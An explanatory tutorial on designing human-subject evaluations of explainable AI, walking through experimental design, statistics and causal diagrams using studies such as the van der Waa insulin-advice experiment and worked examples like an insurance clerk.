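# Designing Human-Subject Evaluations of Explainable AI: From a Theory of Expected Effects to the Choice of Measures

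## What does a human-subject evaluation of an AI explanation test?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis or a piece of advice. In a human-subject evaluation, researchers give people these explanations and record what they then understand or do. The evaluation tests the claim that having an explanation causes people to differ, in some stated respect, from people who lack it.

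A person with type 1 diabetes has to inject insulin and must judge the dose before each meal. A decision support system, software that gives advice and leaves the decision to its user, recommends a lower dose than usual and explains why. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) built an experiment on this case in *Evaluating XAI*. Nobody can tell how the explanation will affect the person just by inspecting it. It might teach the person how the system works, so that they can predict its later advice. It might only make the advice more convincing, which helps if the advice is right but is dangerous if it is wrong. Or it might have no effect.

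### Styles and forms of explanation

Explanations differ in style, meaning how they structure information. The first two rows below paraphrase illustrations by van der Waa and colleagues. The other two present the same invented advice in styles their experiment did not cover.

| Style | What the person receives | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | An "if... then" statement of where the advice changes | Below 10 degrees the system advises a lower dose, above 30 degrees a normal one. |
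| Example | Similar past situations and the advice that proved right in them | Yesterday, at 7 degrees, a lower dose was correct. Two months ago, at 31 degrees, a normal dose was. |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input, marking how much it contributed to the output | Temperature counted for most of this advice, sleep for a little, mood for nothing. |
| Counterfactual | A small change to this case that would have altered the output | At 31 degrees today, all else equal, the advice would have been a normal dose. |

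*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that feature attributions were the most common style of explanation. A rule and a counterfactual can look alike, but the rule covers every case on either side of a boundary. The counterfactual covers only one case, so a reader who wants to predict the next piece of advice has to generalise from it.

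Explanation form is how an explanation is presented. The same attribution can appear as a sentence, a bar chart or a colour overlay on an image. If a team compares rules in plain text with examples in attractive charts and the examples do better, the team cannot tell whether the examples themselves helped, because the charts alone could have produced the result.

### The parts of an experiment

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple experiment that shows all the parts of a human-subject evaluation. The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them irregular curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. Random wiggles elsewhere looked similar, so the researchers coloured part of each curve, as a feature attribution would, to mark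 the stretch behind the AI's answer. Participants practised on 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each. They then predicted its answer for 20 new curves without feedback, a task called forward simulation.

The coloured area overlapped the decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, depending on the group. This overlap is the independent variable, which the experimenters set, and each of its settings is a condition. The share of correct predictions is the dependent variable, which they record to see whether it changes with the overlap. The textbook chapter *Design* uses the plainer words "manipulation" and "measure" instead of "independent variable" and "dependent variable".

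Baer and colleagues wanted to measure people's understanding, which nobody can observe directly. Such a quality is called a construct, and the task or question that stands for it in a study is called a measure. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct, and reliability is the degree to which it gives consistent results. A measure may capture its construct less well than a researcher hopes. Of the 23 participants who saw fully correct colouring and predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used.

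Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, which allows a conclusion about cause. If people had picked their own condition, the more diligent might have gathered in one of them. With random assignment, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of a difference in results chance could explain.

It does not protect against a confound, which is something other than the explanation that could produce the same result, such as the charts in the example above. Baer and colleagues therefore kept the colours and their smoothness the same in every condition. They also chose meaningless curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

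A control condition is a version of the study without the element being tested. Van der Waa and colleagues gave one group the insulin advice with no explanation. Baer and colleagues had no such group, since everyone saw some colouring. Their experiment can therefore show that accurate colouring works better than inaccurate colouring, but not whether badly placed colouring is merely useless or leaves people worse off than an uncoloured curve would.

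Both of these experiments used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one condition. In a within-subjects design, each person goes through every condition, so the comparison is not affected by chance differences between groups. According to *Design*, a between-subjects study typically needs two to eight times as many people for the same precision, so the chapter recommends within-subjects designs wherever they are possible. Yet Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of their explanation studies were between-subjects, about 30% were within-subjects and the rest were mixed. This is partly justified, because an explanation is meant to teach, and a participant who has learned the system's rule from one explanation cannot unlearn it before seeing the next. Counterbalancing, which varies the order of conditions from person to person, spreads this carry-over evenly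 but does not remove it.

In the four conditions tested by Baer and colleagues, average accuracy was 69.0% with full overlap and fell to 62.5%, 54.4% and finally 52.5% as overlap decreased to 55%. Guessing would give 50%.

- A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were in truth no effect. It is not the probability that there is no effect, a confusion that *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts among the severe and widespread ones.
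- An effect size states how large a difference is, either in plain units (here 16.5 percentage points between the best and worst colouring, about three more correct answers in twenty) or as Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of individual scores (here 0.87).
- A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and states how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 for no such tendency.

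The size of a difference should be reported with its p-value, because with enough participants even a trivial difference yields a small p-value, as *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* warns. For a beginner, it is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and take a p-value above the customary limit of 0.05 as proof of no difference. Between 100% and 85% overlap, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with a p-value of 0.059. The data fit both no loss at all and a loss of almost 15 points, and Baer and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Between 70% and 55% overlap, a second test, planned in advance, ruled out a drop of ten points or more.

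### Why computed scores cannot settle the matter

Most XAI researchers evaluate explanations without any participants. The score they use most is faithfulness, also called fidelity or correctness, which measures how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. One way to compute it is to delete the inputs that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly treat faithfulness as a relation between explanation and model that doesn't depend on human interpretation. Researchers can therefore compute the score repeatedly with little effort, but it doesn't measure whether anyone benefits, because a person still has to notice the explanation, interpret it correctly and use it.

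The experiment with the curves shows how much can go wrong in that step. Even with perfectly placed colouring, people averaged only 69% correct. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance, and only 14 could describe the pattern behind the classes. The style of explanation may be part of the difficulty, because the colouring showed where the decisive stretch was but not what to look for in it. Across all conditions, 23 participants described only the coloured areas and never the curve beneath. The curves were artificial and there was no trained model, so the 69% doesn't estimate how people would do with a real product. The artificial set-up did, however, let the researchers control exactly how correct the explanations were, which nobody can do with a real model whose true reasons are unknown.

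Faithfulness still matters. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the colouring was badly misplaced, and an unfaithful explanation will mislead people even if they understand it perfectly. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking fidelity before running the user study. That order seems right, because a poor fidelity score can rule out an explanation, but one that scores well still needs testing with people.

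Other computed scores have done no better so far. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) calculated seven standard scores for 85 counterfactual explanations and had 167 people rate the same explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all explanations, only one score correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.31). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. One score, for how unrelated the changed features are to each other, correlated negatively with satisfaction for explanations about mushrooms and positively for those about obesity. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, so within a topic it could detect only strong correlations. It also collected opinions, and a score that doesn't match what people like could still match what helps them. The little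 evidence on that point is discouraging. Baer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people predicted the outputs of image classifiers, again with no clear link between correctness scores and the accuracy of the predictions.

### How rarely researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. Their broad search, for terms such as "explainable AI" in titles and abstracts, returned 18,254 papers. A narrower search kept the 253 that also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people scored each of these and judged that 128 included a study with people, 109 did not, and 16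 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254, which is the basis for the title's claim.

That percentage is better treated as a lower bound. The narrower search did not include "user study" or "participants", and nobody read the other 18,000 papers to check for missed studies. The search would not have matched the abstract of the experiment by Baer and colleagues, which had 200 participants. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers, review articles and everything not in English. They point out that even if the share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

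Wider searches find more user studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases and kept 82 user studies in healthcare alone, after discarding those that lacked a real AI model or suitable participants. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, 81 of them with fewer than 100 participants. Rong and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% for the share of XAI evaluations that involve people. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, mention an older review of 62 papers in which 41% had no user evaluation, so more than half did. The share depends heavily on which papers are counted, and there is no good estimate for the field as a whole.

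A more reliable finding from the count by Suh and colleagues is that 46% of the 237 on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts used the vocabulary of human testing contained no test with people. Some argued that their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier. The other 128 papers did include studies with people, but these were often poor. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly defective.

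### Why the measure comes last

A yes-or-no question about explainability does not measure a defined construct. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote their recommendations for XAI researchers new to user studies, and arranged them in three groups that follow the order of the steps in a study.

1. Constructs and their relations: define what the explanation is for, state which constructs it should affect and how these affect one another, and draw on existing theory from psychology and neighbouring fields.
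2. Use case and participants: choose the task, the people and the setting in which those expectations can meet a fair test.
3. Measures: choose the questions and tasks that stand for each construct, preferably combining what people report with what they do.

A team that starts from the third group decides what it tests without noticing. If the insulin team uses a questionnaire it already has, with the item "I understand how the system works", it will test perceived understanding, even if it reports the result as understanding. The two can differ widely. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the group with the worst colouring agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance. If the team instead counts how often people follow the advice, the count can rise because people have learned to recognise good advice or because the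 explanation has led them to follow all of it.

The second group has to come before the third for a similar reason. If the insulin system in the study never errs, participants decide correctly exactly when they follow its advice, and the team cannot use any measure to tell a persuasive explanation from a helpful one. The team has to build errors into the use case, and it will know to do so only if it has already written down that persuasion and task performance are different constructs.

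In practice, researchers sometimes have to go back and redefine a construct because nobody can measure it well. Van der Waa and colleagues were interested in whether people trust the system to the right degree, but they judged trust too hard to define and measure. They studied system understanding, persuasive power and task performance instead.

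## What does a study built on a theory of expected effects look like?

Before measuring anything, van der Waa and colleagues wrote down how they expected rule-based and example-based explanations to affect people receiving insulin advice, and why. They expected the two styles to have nearly opposite effects.

Someone who reads enough rules should learn which factor decides the advice and where its threshold lies, and so be able to predict what the system will advise next. But a rule gives no evidence that the advice is good, while an example gives some, because it shows that the same advice was correct on a similar day. With examples, though, readers have to find the threshold themselves. If a lower dose was right at 7 degrees and a normal one at 31, the threshold could be anywhere in between.

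Both explanation styles in the study were contrastive, meaning each explanation compared the advice given with the advice not given. The rules covered both sides of the boundary between the two, and the examples came in pairs, one from each side.

### The causal diagram

Van der Waa and colleagues put their expectations into a causal diagram, a drawing in which each arrow stands for an effect that the researchers expect one thing to have on another. Theirs ran from the two explanation styles to task performance, with two constructs in between. It had four main arrows:

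- Rules raise system understanding, which is a person's ability to tell how the system will behave in a new situation, and why.
- Examples raise persuasive power, which is how far an explanation makes people follow advice whether or not the advice is correct.
- System understanding raises task performance, which is how good the decisions are that a person makes with the system and its explanation.
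- Persuasive power lowers task performance if the advice is sometimes wrong.

An arrow's thickness showed the expected size of the effect. The researchers expected examples to improve understanding only slightly and rules to have little persuasive power. If all this is right, people who get rules should make better decisions than people who get examples.

Measuring the two constructs in the middle, understanding and persuasion, can help a team interpret a finding of no difference in decisions between people with and without explanations. The explanations might have done nothing, or they might have taught people something and also made them too trusting, so that the gain and the loss cancelled out. A team that measured only decisions couldn't tell these two cases apart.

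### A fictitious system and its users

There was no real AI behind the advice. The researchers wrote a fixed set of rules, and each trial described a situation by three factors from a list of nine. More than one unit of alcohol, more than 17 minutes of exercise, or diarrhoea and nausea called for a lower insulin dose than usual. Less than six hours of sleep, a temperature above 26 °C or a tense day ahead called for a higher one. Water, caffeine and mood made no difference and served as fillers. (The rule about 10 and 30 degrees quoted earlier was an illustration and did not belong to this set.)

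The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand and revised them over several rounds with XAI researchers and interaction designers, so that neither style would look better. The results therefore apply to idealised rules and examples, whereas a real XAI method might pick the wrong factor or a poor example.

The participants were healthy people who read a short story about a diabetes patient and imagined themselves in the patient's place. Van der Waa and colleagues preferred them to patients, whose knowledge of diabetes varies widely and can include misconceptions. For the same reason, they sought people who had no close relatives or friends with diabetes and had not learned much about it through work or study. Seventeen of the 90 volunteers did not meet these criteria, but the researchers kept them because they answered questions about diabetes no better than the other participants. That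 check is sensible, but the 17 make up almost a fifth of the sample, and the researchers could easily have repeated the analysis without them.

The study had two experiments, with a different set of 45 people in each. Each experiment had three groups of about 15. One group received rules, one received examples and one received no explanation. In both experiments, participants completed 18 learning trials and then 30 test trials.

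In the understanding experiment, the advice was always correct. During the learning trials, participants read a situation, the advice and, except in the control group, an explanation, and then chose a higher or a lower dose. Nobody told them to study the explanations, and they got no feedback. In the test, they read 30 new situations without any advice. For each one, they predicted what the system would advise and picked which of three factors they thought had determined that advice.

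In the decision experiment, the advice was wrong one time in three. The researchers created these errors by moving three of the system's thresholds while leaving the correct answers unchanged. For example, the system treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 °C, so its advice did not account for heat at 28 °C. During the learning trials, participants learned after each decision whether it was correct, so they could notice where the system went wrong. In the test, they still received the advice and the explanation, and chose a dose.

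The researchers then had at least one measure for each construct in the diagram:

| Construct | What participants did | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| System understanding | Predicted the advice in 30 new situations, and identified the decisive factor in each | Eight ratings of how well they understood the system |
| Persuasive power | Followed the advice, right or wrong, in some number of 30 trials | Nothing |
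| Task performance | Chose the correct dose in some number of 30 trials | Eight ratings of how well they could tell when the advice was correct |

The ratings of understanding referred to the system's output and never mentioned explanations, so the control group could answer them too.

A further questionnaire asked about readability, layout, language, images and colour, to check whether one explanation style was better presented than the other. In their recommendations, van der Waa and colleagues write that participants' views of the two presentations did not differ significantly, but in their results they state that they ran no statistical test on the questionnaire, which weakens this check. Only people in the examples group complained that the information was not concise or well arranged, so the form of the examples may have made them less effective.

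### Results on understanding

The researchers compared the three groups using analysis of variance. This test produces an F value, which is large when the group averages are far apart relative to the spread of scores within each group. The accompanying effect size, partial eta squared, is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with a person's group.

Rules helped people identify the decisive factor (F = 14.8, p < 0.001, partial eta squared 0.41). The rules group did better than both other groups, while the examples group did no better than people without an explanation (p = 0.796). Rules had their most direct advantage on this measure, since a rule explicitly names the factor.

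The groups did not differ reliably in predicting the advice (p = 0.264). The paper reports the same F value and effect size for this result as for factor identification. This is evidently an error, because an F of 14.8 would have a p-value far below 0.001. If the p-value is correct, F was about 1.4 and the effect size about 0.06.

The rules group had therefore learned why the system gave its advice, in that they could identify which factor mattered, but they had not become better at predicting the advice. Baer and colleagues found a similar split in their curves experiment. In one of the groups with less accurate colouring, 17 people could put the AI's rule into words, but 9 of them correctly predicted fewer than 80% of its answers. A definition of understanding that covers both "how" and "why" needs a measure for each. With only one measure, van der Waa and colleagues would have reported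 either that rules produce understanding, based on factor identification, or that they have no effect, based on prediction.

Perceived understanding also differed between the groups (F = 7.2, p = 0.002, partial eta squared 0.26). People with rules rated their understanding higher than people without an explanation did (p = 0.001). In their discussion, the researchers say that rules also scored higher than examples on this measure, but their test of that difference was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.072).

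Perceived understanding had little relation to test results. Its correlation was −0.007 with prediction of the advice and 0.192 with factor identification, and neither was significant. Even the 0.192 may be an artefact of pooling the groups, because rules raised both the ratings and the identification scores. Within the groups, the correlation with factor identification was −0.12 for rules, 0.06 for examples and −0.39 for no explanation. With only about 45 people, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3 for prediction and 0.45 for factor identification, so the study does not show that such ratings carry no information. But they are clearly a poor substitute for a test. A team relying on them would have concluded that rules help people understand the system, and would have missed that people given rules could not predict its advice any better.

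### Results on decisions

Explanations made people follow the advice more often (F = 11.6, p < 0.001, partial eta squared 0.36). Compared with the control group, the increase was significant for examples (p < 0.001) and only just significant for rules (p = 0.049). The two styles did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.068).

The result for rules is fragile, while the result for examples is much stronger. One person in the rules group followed the advice in only a third of the trials. The researchers excluded this person as an outlier and reported that doing so affected the outcome, but they gave only the figures without that person. A p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence when it depends on excluding one person out of 15. The exclusion is also hard to justify by the score alone, because if rules do not persuade people, we would expect some participants to reject most of the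 advice.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow advice even when it was incorrect. But they report only one total for correct and incorrect advice combined, and readers cannot tell from that total alone how much of the increase in following advice was harmful.

Neither task performance (F = 1.7, p = 0.192, partial eta squared 0.08) nor people's ratings of how well they could tell when the advice was correct (p = 0.069) differed reliably between the groups. These ratings barely correlated with the number of correct decisions (r = 0.146, p = 0.350).

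The averages suggest that explanations did make a difference to people's decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the insulin study were correct 65% of the time without an explanation, 70% with rules and 73% with examples. Someone who copied all the advice would have scored 67%. Among the 11 comparisons in the meta-analysis between advice with and without an explanation, the two from the insulin study showed the largest gains, at 0.59 standard deviations for rules and 1.36 for examples. The 95% confidence interval for examples ran from 0.40 to 2.32, which excludes zero.

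That interval conflicts with the non-significant test in the original paper. With these averages and the spreads that Schemmer and colleagues used, three groups of 15 would give an F of almost 5 instead of 1.7. They calculated the spreads from published standard errors and confidence intervals, and if they made a mistake there, their effect sizes for this study are too large. The original test could also contain a mistake. Until someone reanalyses the raw data, the best summary is that performance was somewhat higher with explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

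The size of the groups makes this kind of result likely. With 15 people in each, a two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is very large. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles and estimated that explanations improve performance by 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone. The insulin experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small. Its result can also be misreported as an improvement. Haag cites the study as demonstrating enhanced performance, although van der Waa and colleagues describe the improvements as marginal and not significant.

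### The diagram against the results

| Expected effect | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Rules raise system understanding | Rules improved identification of the decisive factor but not prediction of the advice. |
| Examples raise persuasive power | Examples increased the following of advice. Rules may have done so too, which the theory did not predict. |
| System understanding raises task performance | The experiments did not test this. |
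| Persuasive power lowers task performance | The group that followed the advice most often also made the most correct decisions, though the differences in performance were not significant. |

The study did not test whether better understanding led to better performance, because the researchers measured understanding in one set of people and decisions in another. No participant has both scores, so nobody can check whether those who understood the system best also made the best decisions. The researchers chose separate samples because they doubted that varying the order of the tasks would deal with the carry-over from one to the other. The concern is legitimate, but the drawback is serious, since the main reason for explaining advice at all is the idea that people decide better because they understand better.

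The data on persuasion are better because the counts of followed advice and correct decisions come from the same people. These data do not support the negative arrow. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same idea on 320 people. Participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain income or, in another version, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters of the participants also read an explanation written by GPT-4o, a language model, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

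Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more often and make fewer correct decisions. Explanations did lead people to follow the AI more often, whether its predictions were correct or incorrect, but the effect was small (p = 0.03, partial eta squared 0.03). The accuracy of people's decisions did not change detectably (p = 0.44). The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they did not test persuasion alone, but such language should make any harm easier to detect.

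Together, the two studies support the claim that explanations persuade people, but cast doubt on the claim that persuasion leads to worse decisions. This is probably because the second claim is too simple. Someone who follows all advice more readily gains when the advice corrects a mistake they would have made, and loses when it talks them out of a right answer. If the advice is right most of the time, the gains can make up for the losses. Persuasion would then lower performance only for some combinations of system and user, and a theory should state which ones.

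### Why rules did not help people predict the advice

Van der Waa and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the missing effect on prediction. One is that the advice was too intuitive. Even without an explanation, people identified the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. If participants could work out much of the system from common sense, they had little left to learn from an explanation.

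This is plausible, especially because each factor in the system's rules changed the dose in only one direction. For example, alcohol always lowered the dose and heat always raised it. Participants in all three groups could learn these directions from the 18 pieces of advice in the learning trials, and might then predict much of the later advice without knowing any thresholds. Rules would have had more chance to prove useful in a use case where the same factor sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the dose.

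The other possible reason is that neither style of explanation included causes. A rule links a temperature to a dose but leaves out how heat affects the body or the insulin. After the experiment, most participants who had received explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. The researchers consider the lack of causes the main reason why explanations improved neither prediction nor task performance, and they propose to study explanations that include the reasons behind the system's behaviour.

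The evidence for this second account is weaker than for the first. It comes from informal conversations held after the results were known, and people's views of what would have helped them may be no more accurate than their ratings of their own understanding. No group in either experiment received a causal explanation, so the account is a new hypothesis. Testing it would require another group that receives the same rules with the reasons for them, and a task hard enough that people without any explanation do poorly.

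## How do you write down what an explanation is expected to change?

Van der Waa and colleagues recommend starting from constructs and their relations, but they do not explain how to develop a diagram of them. The six steps below do this for an invented case. A clerk at an insurance company decides whether to pay or refuse small claims, with advice from an AI system. The company wants to add a short reason to each piece of advice, such as "Refuse, because the receipt is more than 90 days old."

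1. Name the purpose. Chromik and Schuessler (2020), in *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI*, distinguish nine: showing how a system works, letting users correct it, raising trust, persuading, satisfying, helping people decide well, helping them decide quickly, teaching, and exposing defects. Some of these can conflict. The insurer wants good decisions, so it would not count a faster or more trusting clerk as a success.
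2. Define the purpose as a construct. "Better decisions" is too vague, because it leaves open whether a wrongly refused claim is as bad as a wrongly paid one. The team treats them as equal and settles on task performance, defined as the share of claims that the clerk decides correctly with the advice and the reason on the screen.
3. List the intermediate constructs and the confounds. The team asks what has to change in the clerk before the decisions can change, and what else could change them. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, sort the features of such studies under user, explanation, model, task and environment, and study design, which makes a handy checklist. Here it brings up the clerk's experience, the length of the added text, the system's error rate, time pressure and the order of the claims.
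4. Draw the arrows. An arrow from X to Y claims that Y would change if somebody changed X and nothing else. A missing arrow is also a claim, namely that X has no direct effect on Y.
5. Give each arrow a sign, a rough size and a reason. The reason usually comes from psychology. The size can come from earlier studies or from the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, observe that even highly motivated researchers often cannot predict a size and fall back on a conventional "medium" effect of half a standard deviation. For explanations that would be wildly optimistic, given Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09.
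6. Write down which result would count against each arrow. "No significant difference" will not do, because a small study often produces that result even when the theory is right. If the team expects clerks to catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice, it could commit itself to dropping the arrow if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely below 10 points.

Once the last step is done, the team learns something even if its hypothesis is rejected. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that a rejection is informative when it falsifies a theory that other people may have accepted as true.

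### Two theories about the same clerk

Suppose that without explanations the clerk accepts 80% of the right advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice. There are only two options, so a clerk who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision.

Theory A is about understanding. The clerk learns from the reasons that the system applies the 90-day limit to everyone, including people who were in hospital and are entitled to more time. The clerk can then spot those mistakes and doubts the advice less in ordinary cases. The team expects the clerk to accept 85% of correct advice and catch 50% of wrong advice.

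Under Theory B, the explanation persuades the clerk because any stated reason makes advice look well founded. The clerk therefore accepts more advice, whether it is right or wrong. The team expects the clerk to accept 90% of right advice and catch only 20% of wrong advice.

If p is the share of advice that is right, the clerk's accuracy is

p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice caught).

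If the system is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The table gives the same calculation for both theories, and for a system that is right half the time.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice caught | All advice followed (p = 0.8) | Accuracy (p = 0.8) | Accuracy (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 30% | 78% | 70% | 55% |
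| Theory A | 85% | 50% | 78% | 78% | 67.5% |
| Theory B | 90% | 20% | 88% | 76% | 55% |

Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the theories at p = 0.8. In 50 claims, the clerk would decide 39 correctly under A and 38 under B, a difference few studies could detect. The ten claims with wrong advice distinguish the theories much better. Without explanations, the clerk would catch three of the ten errors. With explanations, the clerk would catch five under A and two under B, so the theories predict changes in opposite directions.

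The overall share of advice followed is hard to interpret by itself. Under A it stays at 78% because the clerk accepts more right advice and less wrong advice, and the two changes cancel out. A team that looked only at this total would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

Under B, the clerk's accuracy rises ten points when the advice is right and falls ten points when it is wrong. The overall change is 0.1p − 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1(2p − 1), which is a gain of 6 points at p = 0.8, zero at p = 0.5, and a loss below that. The gain under A is 0.05p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 − 0.15p, which shrinks as the system improves because there are fewer errors left to catch. The two gains are equal when p is about 0.86. With a system that is right 95% of the time, persuasion (B) adds 9 points and understanding (A) adds just under 6.

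A team that tested such a system and recorded only overall accuracy would prefer the persuasive explanation. That choice could be correct if the system stays that accurate and missing an error does no more harm than rejecting good advice. But the team should make the choice deliberately, which requires recording results separately for trials where the system's advice was right and trials where it was wrong.

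### Mediators, moderators and confounds

A mediator is a construct through which an explanation affects an outcome. The mediator is system understanding in theory A, and it is persuasive power in theory B. An explanation may affect task performance through both at once, so the clerk's diagram should have two paths from the explanation to task performance, as the insulin diagram did.

A moderator changes the size or sign of an effect. A diagram can show it as an arrow pointing at another arrow. The system's accuracy moderates the effect of persuasion on performance, as the formula for theory B shows. The clerk's experience probably moderates the effect of explanations on understanding, because somebody who has worked with the system for years has less to learn from them. By writing down moderators before the study, the team states where the theory should hold. If the team adds them only after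 a disappointing result, it can use them to excuse almost any failure.

Confounds can enter the diagram in two places. The first is the explanation itself. The added text takes time to read, and a clerk who spends longer on each claim may make better decisions for that reason alone. A suitable control condition can deal with this.

Other confounds affect both the mediator and the outcome, and these are harder to handle. For example, a diligent clerk reads the explanations closely and also checks the receipts. Random assignment keeps diligence from biasing the comparison between people with and without explanations, but within each group the diligent clerks will still understand the system better and make better decisions. The team would therefore find a correlation between understanding and performance even if understanding had no effect on performance.

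The team can measure diligence or experience before the study and control for it in the analysis. Anything measured afterwards needs more care. Van der Waa and colleagues checked for confounds by asking participants at the end how accurate they thought the system was. But explanations may change that opinion, which would make it another mediator, and holding it constant statistically would then remove part of the effect under study.

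### The chain from explanation to mental model to performance

A team can start its diagram from an existing framework. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a chain in which good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, meaning an understanding of how the AI works. The mental model then leads to good performance and appropriate trust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, arranges the same constructs differently. In its framework, explanations improve mental models and performance, which in turn produce appropriate trust.

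The direction of the arrow between trust and performance affects how one would test it. If trust follows from performance, clerks have to see how their decisions turn out before their trust can adjust, so a study that doesn't give them this feedback would miss the effect. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites a proposal by Muir for the opposite arrow, in which better performance results from greater trust. It also stresses that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified, so a plain "explanation raises trust" arrow would point to the wrong goal.

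The start of the 2018 chain is doubtful. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, which is close to perceived understanding. In the insulin study, perceived understanding had almost no correlation with how well participants predicted the advice.

The chain also includes only helpful effects, so a team that adopts it unchanged cannot use it to explain the finding that clerks with explanations accept more wrong advice. Adding a second path through persuasive power lets the theory predict harm as well as benefit.

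### What data can say about an arrow

Randomly assigning who receives an explanation lets an experiment directly test any effect of the explanation. Researchers do not usually control who understands the system, so the evidence for an arrow that starts at understanding is much weaker, even in a randomised experiment.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) shows the difference. In the study, 128 people saw seven visualizations of how AI models reach their outputs, such as a heatmap marking a suspected defect on a circuit board. Everyone saw each picture once alone and once with a text about it written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model. The study counterbalanced whether the pictures with text came first or last. After each picture, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

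The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that occurs through a mediator and the remainder. They averaged each person's ratings separately with and without the text and calculated the difference between the two averages.

- The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points on average. This is path a.
- It raised trust by 0.255 points. This is the total effect, c.
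- Among people whose understanding rating rose by one point more, trust rose by 0.682 points more. This is path b.
- The indirect effect is a × b = 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.115 to 0.380.
- The direct effect is what remains of c, 0.016 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Perceived understanding statistically accounted for almost the entire gain in trust. The experiment gives good evidence for paths a and c because the researchers controlled when people saw the text, but the evidence for path b is only a correlation between two changes in ratings.

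Such a correlation can be misleading. Suppose the text is elegantly written, and half of the readers raise both ratings by one point because the writing impresses them, while the other half change nothing. Then a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is 0.5, so the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero. The analysis would show complete mediation, although neither rating influenced the other.

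Something like this could well have happened in the study. The language model was instructed to include accuracy improvements where available, and the text about the circuit board stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Such a figure gives readers a reason to trust the prediction whether or not they understand the heatmap, and it may also make them feel better informed. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes the general problem. If an analysis leaves out a mediator that correlates with the chosen one, it attributes the effects of both to the chosen one.

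The arrow could also point from trust to perceived understanding, with people who trust a prediction feeling that they understand it. *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures* (2023) discusses how diagrams with different arrows can fit the same data equally well. If trust were the mediator, about 0.22 of the 0.351-point gain in perceived understanding would run through it, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that ignores one control variable. The reversed account leaves more of the effect unexplained, but that does not refute it, since measurement error alone can shift such shares.

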